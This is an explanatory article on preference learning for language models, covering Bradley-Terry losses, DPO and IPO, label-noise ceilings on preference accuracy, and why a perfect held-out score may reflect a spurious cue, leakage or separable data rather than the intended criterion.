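# When a perfect preference accuracy score signals a trivially separable dataset

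## What a preference accuracy score measures

Preference learning is a family of methods for training language models from comparisons. A person, or another model acting as judge, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a preference pair. Developers gather thousands of these pairs, partly because comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. The choices should reflect the intended criterion, which is the quality the developers want more of, such as correctness or honesty.

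Developers use the pairs in two main ways. They can train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, and then use that number as the target when training the language model. Or they can train the language model directly on the pairs, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO). In both cases, they can check the result by measuring preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, which would be about 50% for random guessing.

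A score close to 100% may mean that the model has learned the intended criterion. It may also mean that the pairs are trivially separable, so that a cue other than the criterion, such as length, is enough to rank every pair correctly. The score is the same in both cases because it is only the fraction of pairs that the model ranks correctly.

### From comparisons to a loss

Most preference training rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues state it for language models:

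$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and the left side is the probability that a judge prefers the first. The function $r$ gives each response a hidden score, called its reward. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 2 for the first response gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and any term that depends on the prompt alone drops out.

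Nobody observes $r$, so developers fit a stand-in $r_\phi$, often a language model with one extra linear layer that outputs a single number ($\phi$ stands for its adjustable weights). They look for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

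where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, $y^+$ is the chosen response, $y^-$ is the rejected one and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The loss on a pair is small when the chosen response is far ahead and large when the rejected one leads. It never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing even on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then scores fresh responses from the language model. Training raises that score, minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen starting copy, the reference model. DPO does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to the penalised problem. The best language model, or policy, takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales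 so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, and a large $\beta$ holds the policy close to the reference. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. $Z(x)$ is expensive to estimate, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's. What remains goes into the same loss as before:

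$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

with $\theta$ for the weights of the policy in training. The score $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, gets the whole loss into four lines of code. Its inputs are four numbers per pair: the log-probabilities of the two responses under the two models.

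### Margin and accuracy on three pairs

The margin of a pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. For a reward model the scores are its outputs, and for a DPO model they are implicit rewards. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Take three invented pairs and a DPO model with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Pair | Log-probability under the reference (chosen / rejected) | Log-probability under the policy (chosen / rejected) | Implicit reward (chosen / rejected) | Margin |
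|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 / −40 | −48 / −46 | 0.2 / −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −30 / −35 | −36 / −81 | −0.6 / −4.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | −20 / −60 | −21 / −60.5 | −0.1 / −0.05 | −0.05 |

In pair 1, the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 2, which is multiplied by 0.1 to give a reward of 0.2. The rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 6, giving a reward of −0.6, so the margin is 0.8. Only pairs 1 and 2 have positive margins, so accuracy is 67%. The average margin is about 1.6.

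Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. If a little more training raises the third margin from −0.05 to 0.05, the Bradley-Terry probability of the right choice rises only from just under 49% to just over 51%, but accuracy jumps from 67% to 100%. If the three margins were instead 0.01, 0.01 and −9, accuracy would again be 67%, even though the average margin would be about −3 and the model would be badly wrong on one pair.

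Conventions differ on ties. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) counts a margin of exactly zero as half a correct answer, while Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of the TRL library, counts a pair as correct only if the chosen response has a strictly higher reward. At the start of a DPO run, the policy and reference are the same model, so every margin is zero and accuracy is 50% under the first rule but 0% under the second. The score from random guessing also depends on how many responses are compared. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025), a benchmark for reward models, mostly compares one chosen response with three rejected ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%.

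The sign of a margin also doesn't show which of the two responses moved. Pair 2 has the largest margin in the table, yet its chosen response has become about 400 times less probable than it was under the reference model. The DPO loss permits this because the rejected response's probability fell much further. Lambert describes the same pattern in a real DPO run on a small Olmo model, and according to Hugging Face, DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing rejected responses more than by promoting chosen ones. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports that, across 16 DPO configurations for a tool-using agent, the sign of the chosen response's implicit reward was a better guide to which checkpoint to keep than either margin or accuracy. Sixteen configurations on one benchmark are weak evidence for a general rule, but the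 check needs no extra logging because the TRL software already records that reward.

### Two accuracies for one DPO model

A DPO model has a second kind of accuracy, ranking accuracy, which is easily confused with the first. It is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one, with no reference model involved. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider ranking accuracy the more practical of the two because users get samples from the policy, not from a ratio between two models.

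The two measures in the table differ on two of the three pairs. Pair 1 has a positive margin, but the rejected response is still more probable under the policy (−46 against −48). Pair 3 has a negative margin, but the chosen response is much more probable under the policy, as it already was under the reference model. Both accuracies are 67%, but each measure gets a different pair wrong.

The margin equals $\beta$ times the *change* in the gap between the two log-probabilities. In pair 1, the reference model gave the chosen response a log-probability 10 lower than the rejected one. The policy needs a margin of 1.0 to close that gap, and it has reached only 0.8. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the reference model favours the rejected response by a log-ratio of $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss on that pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$ or below.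 For pair 1 that threshold is 0.31, and the loss is 0.37.

Real models often don't reach that threshold. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly, although the margins on those pairs had risen throughout. Zephyr-7B-DPO, a finished DPO model, ranked 42% of pairs correctly on another dataset. Length explains part of this, because chosen responses tend to be longer and longer text tends to have a lower probability. Adjusting for length raised the figure to 54%.

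Researchers disagree about how much better a perfectly trained model would do. For Zephyr, Chen and colleagues put the ranking accuracy of the ideal solution between 90% and 100%, depending on $\beta$. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated that for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a different dataset, even the optimal RLHF policy would not prefer the chosen response on 45.5% of pairs. Some of the disagreement may come from the different models and data, but most of it probably comes from how strong each group takes the preferences to be. Chen and colleagues infer strength from the share of raters who agreed, and treat a unanimous vote as near certainty. In the calculation by Yang and colleagues, the rewards shift the log-probability gap between the two responses by only 0.20 on average, while the reference model's own gaps have a standard deviation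 of 46.69, so the shift rarely changes which response is preferred.

DPO software reports the first kind of accuracy. Hugging Face's trainer logs the proportion of examples in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. It also logs the average log-probability of chosen and of rejected responses, but these averages do not show which response in each pair is more probable. The trainer could therefore, in principle, log 100% accuracy for a policy that still assigns a higher probability to every rejected response than to its chosen counterpart.

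Ranking responses is also a different skill from writing them. Razin and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters to tell Hamiltonian cycles (routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start) from other orderings of the same points. The model's implicit reward correctly ranked every training pair and 99.3% of the test pairs. But when it had to generate cycles itself, the model produced no correct ones.

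### What a random split holds out

A model can memorise its training pairs, so developers report accuracy on held-out pairs. The simplest way to get these is a random split, in which developers shuffle the dataset, set aside about a tenth, and train on the rest.

A high held-out score rules out pure memorization, because a model that had only stored the training pairs would do no better than chance on new ones. The model must have found some regularity that carries over from pair to pair, but the score doesn't show which one. The random split ignores what is in the pairs, so whatever is common in the whole dataset is about equally common in the training and held-out sets. If the chosen response is the longer one in 80% of all pairs, it will also be longer in roughly 80% of the held-out pairs; with 200 held-out pairs, chance would seldom move the figure outside 74% to 86%. If the chosen response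 is longer in every pair, a model that only picks the longer response will score 100% on pairs it has never seen.

The wider problem is called underspecification, in which a training procedure gives reliable results on held-out data from the same source but variable results on anything else. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) demonstrated it for reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of the same language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which made 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out pairs of summaries, the 25 models with three billion parameters averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models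 with nearly the same held-out score can therefore disagree on new material, though this doesn't prove that any of them relied on a cue. Sixteen summaries may include several of nearly equal quality, and models that are right 71% of the time can disagree often.

### An invented case: honesty and flattery

Suppose a team wants to teach a model to prefer honesty over flattery. It puts together 2,000 prompts in which users show their own work, a poem or a business plan, and want to know whether it is any good. Model A, under instructions to be candid, writes every chosen response. Model B, under instructions to please, writes every rejected one. The team shuffles the pairs, trains a reward model on 1,800 of them and measures its accuracy on the other 200. The held-out accuracy is 100%. (The dataset and the result are invented, and the story would run the same way with DPO.)

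Luck is a poor explanation for a perfect score on 200 pairs. If the reward model were wrong on 1.5% of pairs from this source, it would get all 200 right less than one time in twenty. Disagreement between judges can lower the score when humans label the pairs, but it doesn't here because each label depends only on who wrote the response.

The reward model may have learned the criterion. The candid responses mention that the business plan has no customers and the flattering ones don't, and the scores may reflect that difference. If so, the team has what it wanted.

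It may equally have learned a cue to which language model wrote each response. Two language models differ in more than honesty, and one may favour short paragraphs while the other favours exclamation marks. Because authorship predicts the label in all 2,000 pairs, including the 200 held-out ones, any habit that reliably distinguishes A's prose from B's would be enough for a perfect score. DPO may make this more likely. Razin and colleagues trained ordinary and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data and loss, and found that the implicit ones relied more on the specific words in a response.

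Or the test data may have leaked. If many of the 2,000 prompts are light rewordings of one another, the shuffle will have put near-copies of the test pairs into the training set, and memorization could then explain the score. Malik and colleagues checked for a related kind of overlap when building their benchmark, comparing their prompts with twenty widely used evaluations to make sure that none recurred.

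More than one of these can be true at once. A reward model could weigh both candour and A's punctuation. Its accuracy is 100% whatever the proportions, as long as the sum favours A in every pair.

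## The highest score that noisy judgements allow

When people label the pairs, which they didn't do for the invented honesty dataset, they often disagree, so no model can predict all their choices. The highest possible preference accuracy is therefore usually well below 100%.

### The ceiling for single votes

Take a pair with responses A and B, and suppose that a person drawn at random from the pool of raters prefers A with probability $p$. One such person labels the pair. A model that ranks A higher matches the label with probability $p$, and a model that ranks B higher matches it with probability $1-p$. The model can't know which rater happened to get the pair, so its best strategy is to side with the majority. Over $N$ pairs, its expected accuracy is at most

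$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(p_i,\, 1-p_i)$$

If $p$ is 0.7 for half the pairs and 0.9 for the other half, the ceiling is 80%. A score can be slightly higher by luck. On 200 such pairs, the best possible model would usually score between 75% and 85%, but it would get all 200 right only about once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

The missing 20% is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) note in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* that it is zero only when the classes are completely separable.

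Under the Bradley-Terry formula, $p$ depends on the gap in quality between the two responses, so the ceiling depends on which responses the developers compare. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) calculates this ceiling for two responses sampled from the same language model, assuming that quality follows a bell curve. Raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly if the standard deviation of quality is 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and 84.3% if it is about 3.2. A reward model that ranked every pair correctly by true quality would therefore score only 67.5% in the first case.

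### Agreement between raters is a different number

The rate at which two raters agree is too low to use as the ceiling. Two raters agree if both pick A or both pick B, which has probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. That is 58% at $p = 0.7$ and 82% at $p = 0.9$, so raters in the example agree on 70% of pairs, while the ceiling is 80%. A model can score higher than a second rater because it can always pick the response that most raters prefer, whereas a second rater sometimes picks the other one.

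*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses a simulation to show that a model can agree with annotators more closely than they agree with each other. A simple model was trained on labels from two noisy simulated annotators. Its F1, a measure of classification performance that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.67 against the annotators, compared with 0.58 for the annotators against each other. Both annotators followed the same rule, so the result also applies to one person who labels everything twice.

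If two raters from the same pool agree at rate $a$, the ceiling on accuracy lies between $a$ and $\big(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\big)/2$. For 70% agreement, the range is 70% to 82%. The ceiling is at the upper limit when all pairs are equally contested, and at the lower limit when raters are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest.

A more direct estimate needs several votes per pair. The share of raters who pick A is an unbiased estimate of $p$, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of raters, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) sets out. But Ishida and colleagues prove that putting these shares straight into the formula gives a biased estimate of the ceiling. With few raters, the estimate is too high, because small groups are often unanimous by chance. For pairs at $p = 0.75$, three raters per pair would give an average estimate of 81%. With one rater per pair, the estimate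 is 100% for any dataset.

Corrections for this bias can give widely different results. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, compared several on GoEmotions, a set of texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.41 annotators each. For a version with seven emotion classes, the methods' estimates of the lowest achievable error ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%. A ceiling estimated from three or four votes per item is therefore better reported as a range.

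### Voting and filtering

Developers can raise the ceiling by collecting several votes and using the majority as the label. With three voters, the label matches the more popular choice with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$. At $p = 0.75$ this is 84%, and with five voters it is 90%. For a pair that splits people evenly, the ceiling stays at 50% however many people vote.

Discarding the pairs on which voters disagree raises the ceiling much further. In the earlier example, with half the pairs at 0.7 and half at 0.9, the figures are:

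| How the labels are made | Ceiling at $p = 0.7$ | Ceiling at $p = 0.9$ | Ceiling for the dataset | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 70% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Majority of three votes | 78% | 97% | 88% | 100% |
| Three votes, unanimous pairs only | 93% | 99.9% | 97% | 55% |

The people in the pool are equally divided in all three rows. Only the treatment of their votes differs.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such filtering. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from "much better" to "much worse", with no option for a tie. The team kept the three most similar judgements on each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart. It also excluded pairs whose average judgement rounded to zero, 22% of the samples. Agreement, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement),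 rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after the last. Part of the rise is automatic, because dropping the most deviant judgements would increase agreement even among people who answered at random. A new annotator would probably agree with the others less often than the filtered dataset's 0.878 suggests.

### Scores on human votes

Unfiltered votes are much noisier. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for which crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. The team dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, but it didn't filter workers by agreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If both groups had belonged to one pool of raters,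 the accuracy ceiling would lie between 63% and 75%. This range is only a rough guide, because researchers and crowdworkers may well judge differently.

On about 320 test pairs, the reward model agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did, as one would expect from the simulation by Richie and colleagues. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it scored 86%, while humans averaged 75%. Neither result exceeds the ceiling, because the best possible predictor of the labels would score higher than an average person.

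Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested models on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. These votes form the human-preference part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. Each pair of answers has one vote, and ties don't count. A group of language models acting as judges had the highest accuracy, 68.6%, and the best reward model reached 66.6%. Models have improved since 2024, but a better model can't remove the noise from the votes. It is hard to say how much of the remaining error was noise, because one vote per pair doesn't show how divided people were.

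Much of the disagreement is probably about pairs of nearly equal quality. In a test reported in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), specially trained annotators and members of the public judged 209 pairs of responses and could declare ties. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group declared a tie and the other chose a winner. If people must choose a winner on such pairs, some of their choices will be close to random.

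Split votes can still be useful for training. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used a dataset with four annotations per pair and treated agreement among them as a sign of how strong the preference was. Their reward model scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 than one trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

### People who contradict themselves

Some of the noise comes from the same person giving different answers to the same question. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one annotator had scored two nearly equivalent items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 cases. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

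In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, they rated paired prompts inconsistently in 35.7% of 673 cases. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because four of the seven pairs differed in meaning and deserved different ratings. On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the ratings still differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

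These ratings are of single items and may not carry over fully to choices between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They also consider whether the annotators were not paying attention, but report that the inconsistency persisted among those who passed attention checks.

These contradictions were partly systematic, so more votes would not fully average them out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A majority label can therefore be highly predictable and still depend on which annotators were in the pool. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

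### When a score is above the ceiling

A perfect score on a finite test set doesn't prove that the true error rate is zero. If a model is wrong on a fraction $e$ of all pairs from a source, it makes no mistakes on $n$ independent pairs with probability $(1-e)^n$. The largest error rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect score is about 1.5% for 200 pairs, as in the honesty example. This limit is approximately $3/n$, which gives 6% for 50 pairs and 0.3% for 1,000. These figures apply only if the pairs are independent, and 200 comparisons from 50 conversations may provide little more information than 50 independent pairs.

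Even with this allowance, 200 correct answers out of 200 imply that the ceiling is at least about 98.5%, because a model's true accuracy can't exceed the ceiling unless it had some access to the test labels. Two people judging those pairs would then agree at least 97% of the time, which is far more consistent than single human votes on ordinary chatbot responses.

Inoshita treats a score clearly above the estimated ceiling as a sign of a problem, never as evidence of superhuman performance. The estimate may be too low, the test labels may have leaked, or the ceiling may apply to a different kind of label. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) similarly warns that a classifier that outperforms a reasonable model of a human may be learning noise in the dataset.

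It is easy to compare a score with a ceiling meant for a different kind of label. For example, someone may use the ceiling for single votes when the developers kept only unanimous pairs. The labels may also not come from votes at all. If a rule decides every label, or if every chosen response comes from one source and every rejected response from another, then $p$ is always 0 or 1 and the ceiling is 100%.

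Duplicates are another possible explanation, but only if the copies in the training set carry the same votes as the test pairs. A model that has memorised such copies can reproduce even an eccentric choice. If a different person labelled the copy, the memorised label would match the test label only as often as two raters agree, which is no better than the ceiling. If the ceiling is 80%, a model that has memorised copies with the same votes for three quarters of the test pairs, and does as well as possible on the rest, will score 95%. To score 100% on a large test set, it would need such copies of nearly all the pairs.

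Test data can also leak into training less obviously, through the prompts. An HH-RLHF conversation typically contains about four comparisons, and the response that the worker chooses becomes part of the prompt for the next one. If a team shuffled the comparisons individually before splitting them, a training prompt could contain the chosen response from a test pair. Keeping each conversation entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set prevents this. Developers may also train on public benchmarks, knowingly or not. Frick and colleagues removed duplicates from their data but still call leakage "a very real possibility". Their remedy is to collect new votes from time to time.

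### Answers that can be checked

Near-perfect accuracy is legitimate when judges have little to disagree about. If every chosen response answers the question and every rejected one is gibberish, almost all judges will make the same choice, so even labels based on a single vote will contain little noise. The same applies when the intended criterion is factual, such as whether a program runs or a calculation is right.

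Frick and colleagues built a second set of pairs on this principle. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt from the same language model, used automatic tests to mark each one correct or incorrect, and paired correct responses with incorrect ones. The ceiling is 100% if the tests are reliable, but the best accuracy in 2024 was 86% on competition mathematics and only 63% on graduate-level science questions. A stronger model could come close to 100% by solving the problems.

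Some benchmarks mix checkable answers with matters of taste. The original RewardBench includes pairs of correct and buggy programs as well as ordinary chat. This helps explain why a reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on human preferences scored 94.1% on it, far above the best results on Chatbot Arena votes.

Automatic tests can also misjudge quality. A language model may guess the right multiple-choice option after nonsensical reasoning, and the test will mark the response as correct. To limit this, Frick and colleagues generally discarded prompts on which fewer than 10% of a model's responses were correct. They also discarded prompts with more than 90% correct, because they were too easy.

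## What training does when one feature ranks every pair

After a model has found a single feature that ranks every pair correctly, further training keeps increasing the margins. As the margins grow, each update gets smaller, so the model learns less and less about anything else in the responses.

### Separable pairs

The easiest case to analyse is a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of numbers that describes response $y$ to prompt $x$. It might contain the length and the number of exclamation marks, or the thousands of numbers in a language model's internal representation of the text. The score is $w \cdot \phi(x,y)$, with one weight in $w$ for each feature, and the margin on pair $i$ is

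$$m_i = w \cdot d_i, \qquad d_i = \phi(x_i, y_i^+) - \phi(x_i, y_i^-)$$

The pairs are linearly separable if some $w$ makes every $m_i$ positive. They are trivially separable if weights on a few cues are enough to do this. For example, a weight on length is enough when the chosen response is always the longer one.

Fitting $w$ with the Bradley-Terry loss is a form of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Separable data are a well-known problem for logistic regression, as UCLA's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression* explains. If $w$ ranks every pair correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss. For example, when every pair has a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31 per pair. Doubling the weights doubles the margins and cuts the loss to 0.13, and doubling them again cuts it to 0.02.

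In 1984, Adelin Albert and John Anderson proved exactly when this happens. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, restate their theorem that a finite best fit exists only if the data overlap, meaning that every choice of weights other than all zeros gets at least one example right and at least one wrong. Ties don't count as overlap, so if the chosen response is longer in most pairs and equally long in the rest, the weight on length still grows without limit. If length were the only feature, one pair in which the shorter response wins would stop this. With more features, some other combination may still separate the pairs.

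With enough features, even random labels are separable. Candès and Sur cite a result by Thomas Cover that puts the threshold, for large datasets, at one feature for every two examples. A reward model with 4,096 features could almost certainly rank 7,000 randomly labelled pairs perfectly, though it would score about 50% on held-out pairs. The threshold is lower when the labels depend on the features. Perfect accuracy on the training pairs is therefore weak evidence of a cue when the model is large, but strong evidence when three or four features are enough. Candès and Sur check for separation with a linear program, a routine optimisation problem that has a nonzero solution only if some set of weights makes no errors. Running the same program on only length and a few other cues would show whether a preference dataset is trivially separable.

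### The direction of the weights

Weights that grow forever still have a direction, and the direction alone determines the rankings, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of any margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which direction gradient descent approaches. (Gradient descent is the basic training method, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.) For any starting point and any small enough step size, the direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution:

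$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot d_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every pair } i$$

This solution has the smallest norm of all weights that give every pair a margin of at least 1. Training approaches it because, once margins are large, a pair's contribution to the update shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the pair's margin. A pair with a margin of 5 therefore has about 20 times the influence of a pair with a margin of 8. Late in training, the pairs with the smallest margins determine nearly all further changes to the weights.

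This rule does not depend on the intended criterion. A feature that differs greatly between chosen and rejected responses needs only a small weight to produce a margin of 1, so the smallest solution relies on it heavily, even if it is a cue.

Convergence is very slow. After $t$ steps, the loss has fallen roughly as $1/t$, while the weights have grown only as $\log t$ and the error in their direction has typically shrunk only as $1/\log t$. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a neural network that classified small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its error on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the growing weights led it to assign higher probability to its remaining wrong answers. In preference training, too, held-out loss can rise while the rankings improve. If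 the held-out pairs all contain the same cue as the training pairs, the model may rank every pair correctly, and both held-out loss and accuracy will look excellent.

The theorem applies to linear scores and plain gradient descent. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, converged to a different separating direction. They could extend the theorem to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, still presents it as a result about linear classifiers. For a language model, the theorem indicates what is likely but does not prove it.

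### Why beta stops restraining DPO

DPO uses the same loss with a different score, so its margins can also grow without limit. A DPO margin is $\beta h$, where $h$ is the amount by which training has widened the log-probability gap between the two responses. If a fraction $p$ of judges prefer the first response, the average loss on the pair is lowest when the Bradley-Terry probability equals $p$, which requires $h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

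| Share of judges who prefer the first response | Best $h$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | Best $h$ at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 1.39 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.60 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

In the first three rows, a tenfold increase in $\beta$ keeps the policy ten times closer to the reference model, but in the last row it doesn't change the optimum. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) criticizes DPO because, when one response always wins, the best policy under the DPO loss gives the other zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$.

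They add that an ordinary preference can look absolute in a small sample, because a few voters often all agree by chance, and a vote with only one voter is always unanimous.

Not every DPO run diverges, because developers stop training after a limited number of steps. $\beta$ still affects how far the policy has moved by then. A margin of 5 requires $h = 50$ at $\beta = 0.1$ but only $h = 5$ at $\beta = 1$. The weight on length also can't grow forever if noisy labels favor the longer response in some pairs and the shorter one in others, unless the model finds some way to tell those pairs apart. When a cue agrees with every label, no pair counteracts the growth of its weight, so DPO can drive its loss close to zero early in a run.

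Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF with a separate reward model suffers less from this problem. Developers usually regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so $\beta$ can balance those scores against the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it on language models.

Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

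$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target for $h$ is 5, and the loss rises if the policy goes beyond it. The target margin, $\beta h$, is 0.5 at every $\beta$. If there are only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and the first is always preferred, DPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 100% at every $\beta$. IPO's gives it 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 62% at $\beta = 1$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained small policies on three possible responses, with each pair compared once and the results forming a consistent ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the top response at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when $\beta$ was large.

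IPO restrains only the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the policy can still move far from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, for example, the chosen response's log-probability could fall by 10 and the rejected one's by 15, and the pair would meet IPO's target exactly. The lost probability would go to text that nobody had compared. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO because its solution separates the effect of the reference model from the effect of how developers sample the responses.

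*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a loss of probability can occur under DPO. Yan and colleagues trained a small network on four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. At first the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later the chosen responses declined too, and the two unseen responses gained. The paper attributes this to a difference in gradients. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the gradient with respect to that probability explodes, while the gradient with respect to the chosen response's probability vanishes. This contrast depends partly on the choice of units, because the gradients with respect to log-probabilities are always equal in size and opposite in direction, and both fade as the margin grows. The paper also notes that chosen and rejected responses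 often share words and patterns, so making one less likely can make the other less likely too, which is true in either unit.

### How an early cue starves the criterion

For a linear reward model, one pair changes the weights in proportion to

$$\sigma(-m)\, d$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is zero, then 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. It scales the update for every feature in the pair, so a cue that produces a large margin early also shrinks the updates for the criterion, even if the model has barely begun to learn it. Researchers call this gradient starvation.

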